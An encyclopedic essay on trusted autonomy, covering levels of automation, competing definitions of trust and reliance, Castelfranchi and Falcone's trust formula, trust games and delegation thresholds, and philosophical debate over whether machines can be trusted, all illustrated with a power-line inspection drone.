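# Trusted autonomy: how trust in autonomous systems is defined, measured, calibrated and justified

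## What trusted autonomy is and how the field began

Trusted autonomy is the study of when and how people can hand a task to a machine that decides for itself how to do it. Psychologists and philosophers ask what trust is and when it is appropriate to trust a machine. Engineers ask what evidence would show that a machine deserves trust. Some of the work covers machines that hand tasks to one another. The name dates from 2002, and researchers still disagree about what it includes.

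Suppose an operator at an electricity company sends a drone along a power line to photograph the insulators. After a few kilometres the drone is out of sight behind a ridge, and the wind begins to gust. The drone chooses whether to fly on, hover until the gusts pass, or turn back. If it chooses badly, the company may lose the drone, or a rotor may hit a live conductor, and the operator will have to answer for it.

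Much of what the drone does on that flight is automation. *Automation* (2003), a chapter of design guidance from the US Federal Aviation Administration, defines the word as a device independently doing something that a human used to do. Holding a set altitude fits this definition because a pilot once did it by hand, and a control loop now does it by a rule that an engineer fixed beforehand. Deciding what to do about the gusts requires autonomy, the capacity to choose one's own action towards a goal in conditions that nobody fully specified, because no designer wrote down this ridge, this wind and this half-empty battery. Similarly, Abbass, Scholz and Reid (2018) write in *Foundations of Trusted Autonomy* that fairly simple automation is enough where the environment holds no uncertainty.

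Delegation means handing over a task together with the authority to decide how to do it, as the operator did before take-off. If she had kept the decision about gusts for herself, the drone would have had the same task but less authority.

The definition above depends on what the designers could foresee and makes no claim about free will. It is therefore compatible with two points in *Trusted Autonomy*, Wheeler's (2015) report for Australia's Defence Science and Technology Group, both of which seem right. Wheeler observes that a machine can only take the action its program leads it to, which looks more like fatalism than freedom, and that the law makes little distinction between automated and autonomous systems. The definition does leave the boundary between the two blurry, since a drone whose designers tabulated a response to every wind speed up to some limit falls somewhere in between.

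### Ten levels of automation

The best-known attempt to grade how much a machine decides comes from underwater robotics. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, reviewed how people control the manipulators and sensors of remote undersea vehicles, and proposed a scale of ten levels. (Later defence reports say that the scale was work for NASA. The Naval Ocean Systems Center, which was developing an undersea manipulator of its own, named the US Office of Naval Research as the sponsor of Sheridan's undersea research at MIT.) Here is the scale as Wheeler gives it, with the drone in the gusts filled in:

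1. The drone offers no help. The operator reads the wind, decides, and flies by hand.
2. It lists every option: fly on, hover, land, turn back.
3. It cuts the list to a few.
4. It recommends one, say turning back.
5. It turns back if the operator approves.
6. It signals that it will turn back, and does so unless the operator vetoes this within a set time.
7. It turns back, then always reports the fact.
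8. It turns back, and reports if the operator asks.
9. It turns back, and reports only if its software decides to.
10. It decides and acts alone, and ignores the operator.

Retellings of the scale differ on the highest level. *Trusted Autonomy and Cognitive Cyber Symbiosis* (Abbass, Petraki and colleagues, 2015) gives a version in which the computer at level ten still decides whether to tell the human.

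For a drone behind a ridge, the step from level five to level six matters most. At level five, the drone acts only if the operator approves, while at level six it acts unless the operator objects. If the ridge also blocks the radio link, a level-five drone waits in the gusts while its battery drains, and a level-six drone acts on its own choice because the operator cannot veto it.

The scale grades a single decision, but a flight involves many. As Wheeler recounts, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens addressed this in 2000 by dividing the work into acquiring information, analysing it, selecting an action and carrying it out, and judging the degree of automation at each stage separately. The drone might measure and forecast the wind on its own but leave the choice of action to the operator.

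The US Defense Science Board, a committee that gives the Secretary of Defense independent advice, went further. In *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems* (2012), it told the department to abandon "levels of autonomy" altogether. It argued, in part, that the armed services had misread Sheridan. His levels described how a person and a computer share the work at a given moment, but the services had treated them as a development roadmap, with each level harder to reach than the last. The Board also thought the idea of a vehicle being "at" a level was confused, because many functions run at once during a mission, each with its own division of labour between human and computer, and the division shifts as the mission goes on. The drone, for example, has no single level: it steadies itself without asking anyone, may wait for approval before it photographs a private garden, and may turn back unless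 someone vetoes the move within ten seconds.

The Board's practical worry was that teams aiming for a level of autonomy programmed functions for the machine and neglected the displays and tools an operator needed to confirm that it was still pursuing the mission's priorities. In the Board's account, this led to brittle designs, extra staff to fill the gaps, and operators who did not trust the system. The evidence is largely what the Board's own members saw in the services' programmes, and it is hard to know how those programmes would have gone without the levels. The conceptual objection is better supported, because a single drone flight is enough to demonstrate it.

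In place of levels the Board proposed that designers examine a system from three sides. They should go through the ranks of people involved, from the vehicle's operator to the team leader and the mission commander, and ask which decisions at each rank to give to software. They should follow the mission through time, because take-off, routine flight and the response to a surprise may each need a different division of labour. And they should state openly what they are trading away. The Board named five such trades:

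- the best result in expected conditions against resilience in unexpected ones
- efficiency against thoroughness in planning
- central against distributed control
- local against global views
- short-term against long-term goals

For example, a route planner tuned to typical winds finds a shorter path along the power line but fails sooner when the wind is unusual.

All this rested on the Board's view that people and computers achieve autonomy together. The Board held that humans supervise every system to some degree, and that there are "no fully autonomous soldiers" either. It counted any capability that people delegate to a machine as autonomous, including holding altitude, which is a much looser usage than the one above.

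The levels stayed in use despite the advice. Three years later Wheeler still called them a benchmark, and Abbass, Petraki and colleagues reproduced them without criticism. They remain useful for stating who has the final say on one decision at one moment, but a buyer or an operator can learn very little from them about a whole system.

### From operators' trust to internet agents

People studied trust in machines well before anyone spoke of trusted autonomy. In the 1980s Bonnie Muir applied accounts of trust between people to operators' trust in automation. As Abbass and colleagues summarise it, Muir's model defines trust as the expectation that the natural and social order will persist, that the machine will perform competently, and that it will meet its responsibilities where the operator cannot check. Muir advised designers to teach operators how the automation works, give them data on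 how well it performs, let them practise with it, and let them decide which functions to hand over. The aim was for operators to trust the machine only as much as it deserved, and much later research grew from it.

The name came from *Trusted Autonomy* (Huhns and Buell, 2002), a magazine column about software agents on the web. Huhns and Buell predicted that software would soon control missions so long and complicated that nobody could anticipate every situation, or therefore test the software fully. People would have to trust it anyway, and would need "a principled basis for that trust".

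Huhns and Buell suggested three ingredients of trusted autonomy. First, people trust what they understand, so engineers should describe complex systems at a higher level, as team members with roles. Second, trust has to cover how agents behave towards one another. Once security measures have established who an agent is and what it may do, trust concerns whether it chooses the right action from those it is allowed. Third, they proposed giving agents an explicit ethics that people endorse. They wrote that a robotic tank with a philosophy of valuing each human life would not roll over its own troops to complete an assignment.

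The tank is the weakest part of the argument, because somebody would still have to check that its software keeps to that philosophy in situations nobody anticipated, and Huhns and Buell had just declared that test impossible. To their credit, they listed as unresolved whether an explicit philosophy would help a system through an emergency. The point about security has held up far better. The operator has authorised the drone to fly on, hover or turn back, but she can't use a password or permission check to find out whether it will choose well among them. Huhns and Buell's own research was more modest than either idea. They were working out how to compute the credibility of information from the reputation of its sources, somewhat as Google ranks a page by the links that point to it.

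Abbass, Petraki and colleagues, who credit Huhns and Buell with coining the term "trusted autonomy", thought the original notion was too narrow because it covered only internet agents and assumed that trust can be computed. Their paper, which appeared online in December 2015, offered a formal definition that covers any combination of humans and machines. It defines trusted autonomy as a situation in which an autonomous agent willingly makes itself vulnerable to harm by delegating a task to another autonomous agent or to itself.

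The definition also requires that the party receiving the task at least be able to evaluate it, accept it, and communicate that it can do the task. What the paper calls "responsible autonomy" adds the ability to refuse. A drone that compares the forecast with its own wind limits and declines to take off would probably just meet these requirements, but even a drone that flies well would not if it launched on command whatever the weather.

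Abbass and colleagues went further, and held that people can have confidence in a machine with no concept of trust but cannot trust it, since they blame the manufacturer when it fails. Applied strictly, this would exclude the automation that Muir wrote about. They presented it only as a guiding principle, and conceded that other researchers would call these cases trust. The simpler idea worth keeping is that trust involves handing over a task one could have kept, and standing to lose if it goes wrong.

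In the same year, Wheeler defined trusted autonomy as a field of research that aims to minimise the operator's intervention and oversight. Abbass and colleagues treat the operator's exposure as essential to trust, whereas Wheeler's definition does not mention trust, although his wider model of autonomy includes it as one of four factors. His aim is also hard to reconcile with the Defense Science Board's insistence on collaboration. Good delegation can reduce the need for an operator, but the operator's absence is not a reliable sign that a task was delegated well.

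Abbass, of the University of New South Wales, edited the 2018 volume with Jason Scholz and Darryn Reid, two researchers from Wheeler's organisation. It has parts on autonomy, on trust, and on the two combined. The editors objected to the usual method of defining trust between people and then applying that definition to machines, because in a full trusting relationship the machine would also have to trust the person. One chapter discusses "rebellion", in which a system refuses a goal, for instance because the action would be illegal. The editors thought trust requires the ability to refuse, as in the earlier example of the drone that declines to take off.

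### Public programmes

Defence funding features in much of this history. Wheeler dates the Australian defence scientists' Trusted Autonomy programme to 2007. In 2018 Australia set up a larger body, the Defence Cooperative Research Centre for Trusted Autonomous Systems. Australian Defence Magazine's *First Defence CRC for Trusted Autonomous Systems formed* reported its funding as A$50 million over seven years and listed its first members as BAE Systems Australia, RMIT University, the firm DefendTex and the Department of Defence. According to Army Technology, the centre began with three research projects, at sea, in the air and on land. The centre, Trusted Autonomous Systems, described its purpose as effective cooperation between humans and machines, along with a more competitive Australian industry.

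After six years its chief executive, Glen Schafer, claimed in Defence Connect's *TAS an Australian leader in trusted uncrewed and autonomous systems* that the work had led to significant new defence capability, though he was judging it as an insider. The seven years that began in 2018 ended in 2025, and the government has since turned to a new kind of partnership. In *New Defence Research Centre to strengthen Australia's defence innovation ecosystem* (2026), the Department of Defence opened a competition to run the first such centre, which will study energy for military operations. The announcement does not mention the autonomy centre, so it does not show whether that centre has been closed or renewed.

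In 2020, UK Research and Innovation, Britain's public research funder, started a £33 million programme called Trustworthy Autonomous Systems. It had a central hub and separate research groups on subjects such as trust, security and verifiability.

The Australians chose the word "trusted" and the British chose "trustworthy". The field studies both what makes people trust a system and what makes a system deserve that trust, and either can change without the other. A reassuring display on a drone operator's tablet may raise her trust without improving how the drone handles gusts. A better flight controller may improve the handling but leave her trust unchanged if nobody tells her about it. The Defense Science Board conflated the two when it asked for new ways to test autonomous systems and included training techniques that "explicitly build trust", which do good only if the system also performs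 well in tests.

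## Trust, reliance and the decision to delegate

Suppose the operator believes the drone can handle gusts, is willing to send it behind the ridge, and sends it. In everyday speech, the belief, the willingness and the act are each called "trusting the drone", and this causes little confusion because they usually occur together. Researchers have based definitions of trust on each of the three, and these definitions conflict when an operator believes one thing and does another.

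### Attitude, willingness or act

According to *Trust Us* (Wisniewski, Ting and Matzen, 2024), an analysis from Sandia National Laboratories in the United States, papers on trust in AI cite two definitions most often. One comes from *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004), a review of research on why people rely on machines too much or too little. It defines trust as the attitude that an agent, either a person or a machine, will help someone who is uncertain and vulnerable achieve their goals. Older definitions of this kind describe trust as the expectation that, for example, someone will keep a promise or perform a role competently.

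The other definition comes from management research. *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* (Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, 1995) treats trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party's actions. The trustor (the party that trusts) must expect the trustee (the party it trusts) to do something that matters to the trustor. The willingness must hold whether or not the trustor can monitor or control the trustee, so the definition can apply to a drone that has gone out of sight.

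Mayer and colleagues distinguish trust from predictability, confidence and risk-taking. Predictability is not enough for trust, since a manager who always punishes the bearer of bad news is predictable, but employees do not trust him with bad news. The distinction between trust and confidence comes from the sociologist Niklas Luhmann. Trust involves choosing an action while knowing that others may disappoint, whereas someone who leaves home every morning without a weapon, and never thinks of taking one, has confidence. In this sense, an operator who has never wondered whether altitude hold could fail has confidence in it. Finally, trust needs an identifiable party whom the trustor perceives as acting with volition, so a farmer who plants crops takes a risk on the rain but does not trust the weather. Philosophers still disagree about whether a drone can count as such a party.

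Other definitions treat trust as the act of depending on someone, or as the exposed position that results. In this sense, trusting the drone means letting it fly. Lee and See illustrate this group with Roderick Kramer's definition of trust as "a state of perceived vulnerability or risk" that comes from uncertainty about other people's motives and intentions. The
example is odd because a perceived state is in the trustor's head.

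### From belief to behaviour

Lee and See sorted these definitions using a framework from the psychologists Icek Ajzen and Martin Fishbein, in which beliefs lead to attitudes, attitudes to intentions, and intentions to behaviour. The operator believes that the drone held its course on most gusty flights, and a colleague has told her that its battery gauge reads high. Beliefs like these shape her attitude, an evaluation that carries some feeling. The attitude helps to produce an intention to use the drone, which normally leads to reliance, the behaviour of letting the machine act.

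A drone operator's intention to hand over control depends on her trust in the drone, her workload, the effort of setting it up, the risk she perceives and her confidence in her own flying. She might even hand over control just to find out how the drone behaves. If she does intend to delegate, a lack of time or a wrong setting can still stop her.

Lee and See argue that trust should be defined as an attitude. If it were defined as an intention or a behaviour, a tired operator who hands over the controls would count as more trusting than a rested one who keeps them, and researchers could not separate the effect of trust from the effect of fatigue.

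Experiments give some support to separating trust from reliance. Lee and See cite work by Dzindolet and colleagues in which people rejected automated aids more often than human ones, even though they said they preferred the automated ones. In a study by Liu, Fuld and Wickens, participants had more confidence in themselves than in an automated system that was modelled on their own behaviour and performed exactly as well as they did. Someone who looked only at who did the task would learn little about what the participants thought of the machine.

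An operator can trust an automatic function and still not use it. In one incident, an operator is flying a drone by hand close to a power-line pylon when a gust pushes it towards a conductor. She is sure the automatic hover would cope better than she can, but it takes three taps on the tablet to engage and she has about a second, so she fights the gust by hand. If trust is defined as behaviour, she did not trust the hover function, which is plainly wrong. That definition would also suggest the wrong remedy, because she needs a single large button and reassurance would not help. Lee and See mention that some researchers propose a more drastic remedy for such situations, which is to give the automation final authority when a person has no time to engage it.

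In the other incident, an ice storm has closed the roads and grounded the helicopters. The only drone left has misjudged gusts before. The operator thinks it will probably crash, but she sends it anyway because a hospital is running on its generators. If trust is defined as behaviour, her decision to send the drone counts as trust.

Mayer and colleagues can avoid the conclusion that the operator trusts the drone, as they point out that a lack of alternatives can make people cooperate without trust. But she has knowingly made herself vulnerable, and nobody forced her, so their definition excludes her case only because it requires her to expect the drone to perform. Such an expectation is very close to what Lee and See call an attitude.

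Wisniewski and colleagues read Mayer's definition as an intention and Lee and See's as an attitude. They propose calling the attitude "perceived trustworthiness" and keeping "trust" for the intention. This fits Mayer's text imperfectly, because Mayer and colleagues say that the level of trust can stay constant while the stakes change what a person does, and at one point they call the willingness "such an attitude". An intention to send this drone out this afternoon, by contrast, would change if the stakes did. The two definitions are therefore closer than their labels suggest, and both treat the act of relying as separate from trust. Lee and See's terms, trust for the attitude and reliance for the behaviour, are enough to describe both incidents.

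The distinction matters when inferring trust from flight logs. A company that looked only at who was in control would infer distrust at the pylon and trust in the ice storm. Wisniewski and colleagues accept use as a measure of trust only when researchers have controlled for outside factors such as workload and configuration errors.

### The beliefs behind delegation

Lee and See's definition doesn't specify which beliefs an operator needs before she hands over a task. Castelfranchi and Falcone, who worked on artificial agents, describe these beliefs in detail in *Trust Is Much More than Subjective Probability* (2000). They call trust "the mental counter-part of delegation".

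For Castelfranchi and Falcone, trust always concerns a goal and an action that would achieve it, so a trustor without goals could not trust anyone. Our operator, who wants photographs of the insulators, must believe that the drone can take them (competence) and that it will (disposition). She must also believe that she needs the drone or does better with it than without it (dependence), and that the photographs will get taken as a result (fulfilment). If the trustee has a mind, Castelfranchi and Falcone also require her to believe that it has decided to act, will not change its mind, and knows it is capable.

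The 2000 paper deals only with trustees that have minds, but its general account allows for trustees without them. The earlier *Principles of trust for MAS* (Falcone, 1998) began with reliance on objects and tools and worked up to trust that involves morality and reputation. (MAS are multi-agent systems, in which several software agents interact.) In *Trust*, Castelfranchi and Falcone (2020) still hold that people can trust instruments and technologies.

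The account comes with a formula. The degree of trust is the product of three numbers between 0 and 1, each of which expresses how strongly the trustor holds a belief:

degree of trust = opportunity × ability × actual performance

Opportunity covers conditions outside the trustee, such as the weather. For a trustee with a mind, the last factor is the product of its intention to act and its persistence in completing the action. If the operator puts the chance of tolerable wind at 0.9, the drone's ability to fly the route at 0.95, and the chance that it will carry out the task rather than abort without good reason at 0.9, her degree of trust is the product of the three, about 0.77.

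Multiplying the factors this way assumes that they are independent, as Castelfranchi and Falcone note. On a power line they are not, because the wind that worsens the opportunity also tests the drone's ability and makes it more likely to abort. The operator could correct the formula by estimating how able the drone is in tolerable wind, and then how likely it is to carry on given both that wind and that ability.

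The economist Oliver Williamson argued that the word "trust" adds nothing to a calculation of risk. Castelfranchi and Falcone concede that he would be right if trust were merely a subjective probability, but they keep its separate parts because the probability has to be estimated from something. For example, a worried father whose daughter is walking home with a boy asks his son what the boy is like rather than how probable an assault is, because any estimate would have to be based on what the boy is like.

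They also argue that two people, or one person on two occasions, may decide differently at the same overall probability, depending on how it is made up. An operator might rate success at 0.8 because an excellent drone faces a difficult wind, or because a poor drone faces an easy one. If nothing is at stake beyond this one flight, I see little reason for her to treat the two cases differently. But what she should do next depends heavily on which case she is in, because she can wait for the wind to drop if the drone is excellent, whereas a poor drone needs to be repaired or replaced. This seems to me the better half of their reply to Williamson, since she can't tell from the 0.8 alone which to do.

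### The trust game

Game theorists represent delegation as a choice between two players, each with something to gain. Abbass and colleagues include a game of this kind in their paper on trusted autonomy. If the trustor keeps the task, both players get nothing. If she delegates, the trustee can honour the trust or defect:

| | Trustor's payoff | Trustee's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Trustor does not delegate | 0 | 0 |
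| Trustor delegates, trustee honours the trust | G | Z |
| Trustor delegates, trustee defects | −R | W |

Abbass and colleagues define the trustor's temptation to trust as G and the trustee's temptation to betray her as W − Z. Both are positive. In an earlier version of the game, both players received G for honoured trust, and after a betrayal the trustor lost 1 and the trustee gained 1. Raising G therefore also reduced the trustee's temptation to betray her. With four separate payoffs, each temptation can vary independently.

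If the players meet only once and nobody enforces promises, a selfish trustee defects because W exceeds Z. A trustor who foresees this keeps the task, and both get nothing. If Z is positive, both would have been better off had the trustor delegated the task and the trustee honoured that trust.

Abbass and colleagues count the game as a social dilemma when G + Z, the pair's total if the trustee honours the trust, is greater than W, the trustee's payoff from betrayal. This is stricter than necessary if a social dilemma only requires that the pair does better when trust is honoured. The trustor loses R after a betrayal, so the pair's total is W − R, and the natural comparison is whether G + Z exceeds W − R. For example, if G and Z are 1 and R and W are 3, the pair gets 2 from honoured trust and 0 from betrayal, but the game doesn't qualify because 2 is less than W. The stricter condition also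 excludes some cases of their own earlier version, which allowed any G between 0 and 1. At G = 0.4, the pair gets 0.8 from honoured trust and 0 from betrayal, but 0.8 is less than the trustee's payoff of 1 from betrayal.

The game is harder to apply when the trustee is a drone. A drone that hits a conductor has gained nothing by it, so it is not clear what W could be. There are a few ways to fill the gap:

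- The other player could be the manufacturer, whom people blame when a machine fails, as Abbass and colleagues observe. Defecting would then mean selling the drone without testing it properly in gusts, and W − Z would be the money saved, less any damage to the firm's reputation.
- W and Z could be scores in the drone's own software. If the planner earns points for each insulator it photographs and loses few for risking the aircraft, pressing on in a gale may score higher than turning back. The engineers who set the scores can remove this temptation.
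- The failure could be bad luck or a lack of skill. Then there is no second player, and the operator is making a bet, much as the farmer does.

Many ordinary failures are of the last kind, and the trust game explains little about them. Castelfranchi and Falcone had objected to trust games on broader grounds fifteen years earlier. They thought it was a mistake to require that trusting someone gives him a selfish reason to betray. Delegation can also give the trustee a reason to do the job, for example when both share a goal or when he wants to show what he can do, and the trustor still depends on him. The objection is sound, and it is stronger for machines that have no interests of their own.

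There is some evidence that people treat delegating to a machine differently from delegating to a person. Lee and See describe an experiment by Lewandowsky, Mundy and Tan in which participants ran a simulated pasteurisation plant and could hand over control of a pump. Some could delegate to an automatic controller, and others to what they thought was another operator but was really the same controller. Participants who believed they had a human partner were more likely to delegate when they thought others saw them as less trustworthy. This made no difference for participants using the automation, whose delegation followed trust more closely. One explanation is that people share responsibility with a human partner but feel that they alone must answer for a machine. The participants with a human partner seem to have considered how their partner saw them, as people in a game would.

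### When delegation pays

Without the trustee's payoffs, the trustor's side of the game still gives a rule for delegating. Let p be the probability that the drone succeeds. If the operator sends it, she gains G with probability p and loses R with probability 1 − p, so on average she gets pG − (1 − p)R. If she does not fly at all, she gets 0. Sending the drone is better when

pG − (1 − p)R > 0, which means p > R / (R + G).

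With G = 1 and R = 3, the threshold is 0.75, so she should send the drone if its chance of success is higher than that.

In an older definition recounted by Castelfranchi and Falcone, the psychologist Morton Deutsch reserved the word "trust" for cases in which the trustor stands to lose more than she stands to gain. This is the same as requiring R to exceed G, or the threshold to exceed one half. Castelfranchi and Falcone disagreed with this restriction, holding that small risks also call for some trust, only less of it. The formula is consistent with their view, since the threshold falls smoothly as R shrinks.

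Nothing about the drone appears on the right-hand side of the rule. Take a drone that succeeds on nine flights in ten, and change only what is at stake:

| Flight | G | R | Threshold | Send a drone with p = 0.9? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dead line over open fields | 1 | 1 | 0.50 | Yes |
| Live line | 1 | 3 | 0.75 | Yes |
| Live line over a motorway | 1 | 19 | 0.95 | No |
| The same, while a town has no power | 5 | 19 | 0.79 | Yes |

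The drone is equally trustworthy on all four flights, and the operator may trust it equally on each. Refusing to send it over the motorway doesn't mean she trusts it less. Mayer and colleagues similarly proposed that people compare their trust with the risk they perceive, and act if the trust is greater. They did not say what units to use for the comparison. Treating trust as a probability of success provides the units but leaves out the feeling that Lee and See thought essential.

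But the operator usually has options other than not flying. If the best alternative to sending the drone has value A, she should send it when p is above (R + A) / (R + G). If a crew on foot could get some of the photographs, making A 0.4, the threshold for the live line rises from 0.75 to 0.85. In the ice storm, leaving the line uninspected would itself do harm. If A is −2, the threshold drops to 0.25, and an operator who gives the unreliable drone a 40% chance of success is right to send it, even though she reasonably distrusts it.

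The model of Wisniewski and colleagues is most useful here. They point out that someone can judge a machine accurately and still be wrong to use it, because the decision also depends on how she judges the alternative. In their example, a driver knows exactly how good her outdated navigation system is but underrates her own ability to find the way, so she follows its advice when she should have stayed on the motorway. The power-line operator can make the same mistake if she correctly puts the drone's chance at 0.8 but thinks the crew on foot would achieve nothing. She then sets her threshold at 0.75 and sends the drone, although the true threshold is 0.85.

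Other people can also influence the gains and losses that someone expects from trusting. The sociologist James Coleman made the decision to trust depend on these expectations, and *A perceptional view of the Coleman model of trust* describes how recruiters for network marketing schemes exploit this. They tell stories that make recruiting friends and family seem a benefit rather than a loss, until joining looks rational to the recruit. A drone salesman who plays down the losses from an outage does much the same, even if everything he says about the drone itself is true.

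More evidence about p is worth gathering only if it might change the decision. Castelfranchi and Falcone argue that a trustor should stop investigating once another piece of evidence would take more effort to get than it is worth. If the operator is already confident that p is near 0.9, another week of test flights is a waste when the threshold is 0.5 but may be worthwhile when it is 0.88.

They also doubted that the decision should rest on average payoff alone, and added a cap on acceptable damage. The trustor refuses to delegate if the possible damage exceeds the cap, however unlikely the damage or large the gain. The cap makes practical sense. If R is 999 and G is 1, the threshold is 0.999, and an operator cannot tell from a few hundred flights whether her drone meets it. But a cap on the drone alone may just move the danger elsewhere, because a helicopter inspecting the same line can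 fall on the same motorway, with a crew on board.

Few operators will make these calculations before take-off. Lee and See consider such calculations useful for judging how much trust is appropriate, but a poor description of how people come to trust. Experts rarely compare all their options, and feelings often influence a choice before reasoning does. In a gambling experiment by Bechara and colleagues, healthy participants began to sweat slightly when about to make risky choices, and began to avoid those choices, before they could say that they were risky.

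## Whether a machine can be trustworthy, and what that requires

An operator who sends her drone behind a ridge would probably say that she trusts it. Lee and See's definition of trust covers both people and machines, so she could be right. But many philosophers argue that nobody can trust a machine, and that she only relies on the drone, much as she relies on her alarm clock. If they are right, engineers who try to build a trustworthy drone are either attempting something impossible or using the wrong word for their goal.

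### The case against trusting machines

Much of the debate goes back to the philosopher Annette Baier's 1986 paper *Trust and Antitrust*, in which she argued that trusting someone, unlike merely relying on them, means depending on their good will. In the usual story, Immanuel Kant's neighbours set their clocks by his daily walk. If he had slept in one day, they might have been disappointed, but he would not have betrayed them, since he did not keep his habits for their sake. Reliance can also outlast trust. After someone has poisoned food in a shop, customers who no longer trust their fellow shoppers may still rely on fear of the new security guards to keep those shoppers from tampering with the food.

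The argument against trusting machines builds on this distinction:

1. Someone who trusts can be betrayed, whereas someone who merely relies can only be disappointed.
2. Only a party with motives or obligations towards her can betray her.
3. Machines have no such motives or obligations.
4. So people can rely on machines but cannot trust them.

*In AI We Trust* (Ryan, 2020) sorts theories of trust into three groups and applies them to artificial intelligence. On a rational account, to trust someone is to predict that they will do as hoped, whatever their motive. On an affective account, the trustor expects good will. Ryan quotes Karen Jones, who wrote that the trustor expects the other person to be "directly and favourably moved" by the thought that someone is counting on her. On a normative account, the trustor expects the other person to do what they ought to, and can blame them if they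 do not.

Ryan accepts that people can have confidence in an AI system, believe it competent and be vulnerable to what it does. That satisfies the rational account of trust, but he thinks this account describes only reliance. He borrows an example from Potter, in which a sexist employer treats his female staff well because he fears legal sanctions. The women may find him reliable, but if they know his motive, he can disappoint them without betraying them. Ryan also draws on Onora O'Neill's observation that competent people with the same evidence should agree about how reliable someone is, but may disagree about whether to trust him. People sometimes trust a party with a bad record, for example when they sign a peace treaty.

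In Ryan's view, an AI system does not meet the conditions of the affective account because nothing matters to it, so it cannot be moved by someone's trust. Nor does it meet those of the normative account, because nobody can hold it responsible.

The distinction between trust and reliance is convincing for people, but its application to machines is less secure. Trust may not require good will even between people, since O'Neill also pointed out that a patient can trust a doctor simply for being professional. The argument is therefore stronger if it rests on obligations rather than good will. Ryan also restricted it to narrow AI, meaning systems for specific tasks, and set general AI aside as speculative. He mostly asserts, rather than demonstrates, that such systems feel nothing, though few people would dispute this for a drone.

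### Ropes, makers and functions

Climbers talk about trusting their ropes, and they feel something stronger than disappointment when a rope fails. In *Trust as an Unquestioning Attitude*, Nguyen thinks this points to a real form of trust, though most philosophers treat it as loose talk. In this form of trust, a person relies on something and has stopped asking whether it will work. A climber who trusts her rope is disposed to accept that it will hold and to brush aside questions about whether to accept this, though a strong enough reason can still make her reconsider.

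Someone crossing a muddy field full of gopher holes relies on the ground at every step but tests it first, so she does not trust it in the sense of relying on it without question. On a pavement, she does trust the ground and can think about something else. Nguyen noticed a similar change in himself after another driver lost control and hit his car head-on. He still thought the average driver had as much good will as before, and he relied on other drivers just as much, but he could no longer do so without questioning it.

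Nguyen explains betrayal by objects in terms of agency. A person who stops questioning a rope has made it part of how she acts, like a hand, and when it fails she feels what people feel when their hands shake or their memory goes. He offers this account as one form of trust alongside the older ones, and does not claim that anyone can morally criticise a rope. He and Ryan therefore disagree less than they seem to, because Ryan could accept that climbers stop thinking about their ropes and still deny that a rope has any obligation to them.

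By Nguyen's standard, an operator who watches the drone's battery reading throughout a flight relies on the drone without trusting it, while one who eats her lunch as it flies behind the ridge trusts it. The standard distinguishes the two operators' attitudes but doesn't establish which of them is right. Nguyen defends unquestioning trust as a necessity for people, who have limited attention and cannot question everything. An operator flying forty drones therefore has a better excuse for not checking them than an operator flying one, even though her drones are no more trustworthy.

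Another way to resist the sceptical conclusion is to say that trust in a machine is really trust in the people who made it. Nguyen attributes this view to Sanford Goldberg, who holds that a person angry at a broken phone is really angry at the company. *Trust in engineering*, by Nickel, similarly describes engineers as people who "stand behind" the artefacts that others rely on directly. Ryan does not object to this view. He writes that users of the auction site eBay rely on its software and trust the company and its staff.

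Abbass and colleagues also blame the manufacturer, and say that people can have only "confidence" in a machine with no concept of trust, because trust requires both parties to understand what trust is. (By confidence they mean an expectation that the machine will perform, which is broader than Luhmann's sense of never considering the alternative.) Unlike Ryan, they treat such understanding as a goal for research, because they think people could trust a machine that was capable of it. But understanding trust does not seem to be enough, since a confidence trickster understands it very well and is still untrustworthy. Baier's account does not support the requirement of mutual understanding either, since she allows that people can be trusted without knowing it.

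Trust in a machine's makers explains who is to blame, but it is a poor guide to whether a particular machine can be trusted. In Nguyen's example, a climber with an old rope needs to know what it has been through since it left the factory, even if the manufacturer had excellent intentions. The same goes for a drone that has had two hard landings and a cheap replacement rotor. Nguyen adds that the makers of some machine-learning systems do not understand how those systems work, so trust in the makers cannot account for all the trust people place in the product. *Network of AI and trustworthy* (2023) proposes that trustworthy AI needs both reliable technology and trustworthy people around it.

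Simion and Kelp (2023), in *Trustworthy artificial intelligence*, challenge the claim that machines have no obligations. They argue that an AI system is trustworthy if it meets the obligations that come with its function. A machine can get its function from its designers' intentions or from its history, as when firms keep making a type of device because earlier copies did something useful. On this view, a drone designed to photograph insulators ought to photograph them, in roughly the sense that a heart ought to pump blood, and the more strongly it is disposed to do so, the more trustworthy it is.

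This account is attractive because it needs neither feelings nor blame. Carter (2023), in *Simion and Kelp on trustworthy AI*, finds it elegant for systems that diagnose cancer, whose function is to represent something correctly, but doubts that it carries over in any simple way to systems with other functions. That doubt applies to much of what a drone does, such as keeping clear of a conductor.

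Another objection is that a machine can fulfil its function perfectly while the function works against the user. Suppose the maker designed the drone to send footage of customers' sites to the sales department. The drone does this without fail, yet the operator should not trust it. Simion and Kelp can answer that trustworthiness is always relative to a task, so the drone is trustworthy at passing on footage, and its record at inspection is a separate matter. That is a fair answer, but the operator still has to find out which functions her drone has and whom they benefit.

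Functional obligations don't explain how a machine could betray someone either. A heart that stops has failed to do what it ought to do, but nobody blames it. Together, the replies give good reasons to say that people can trust machines in some sense, and that machines can fall short of standards that are more than predictions of their behaviour, but they don't show that a drone can betray its operator in the way a colleague can.

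### What depends on the dispute

The previous section's rule for delegation compares the drone's chance of success with what is at stake. That chance is the same whether the operator calls her attitude trust or reliance, so whether she should send the drone this afternoon does not depend on the distinction.

Ryan argues that if people describe a machine as trustworthy, they will be tempted to blame it when something goes wrong, and its makers can escape responsibility. He was responding to the European Commission's High-Level Expert Group on AI, whose 2019 guidelines asked for trustworthiness from everyone and everything in an AI system's life cycle, including the technology itself. *Making Sense of the Conceptual Nonsense 'Trustworthy AI'* (2022) similarly warns against assigning responsibility to things that cannot bear it.

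Andreas Matthias argued that it would be unfair to hold anyone responsible for what a learning machine does, because nobody has enough control over it. Ryan replies that a car manufacturer could not reasonably avoid responsibility for a crash by saying that its software made the decision, and that firms which fear liability will test more carefully. This seems right, and it holds whether or not people call the car trustworthy. Ryan offers no case in which the word "trustworthy" helped a company escape blame, and he cites the expert group's demand for mechanisms that ensure accountability. A power company can call its drone trustworthy and name the person responsible for it in the same document.

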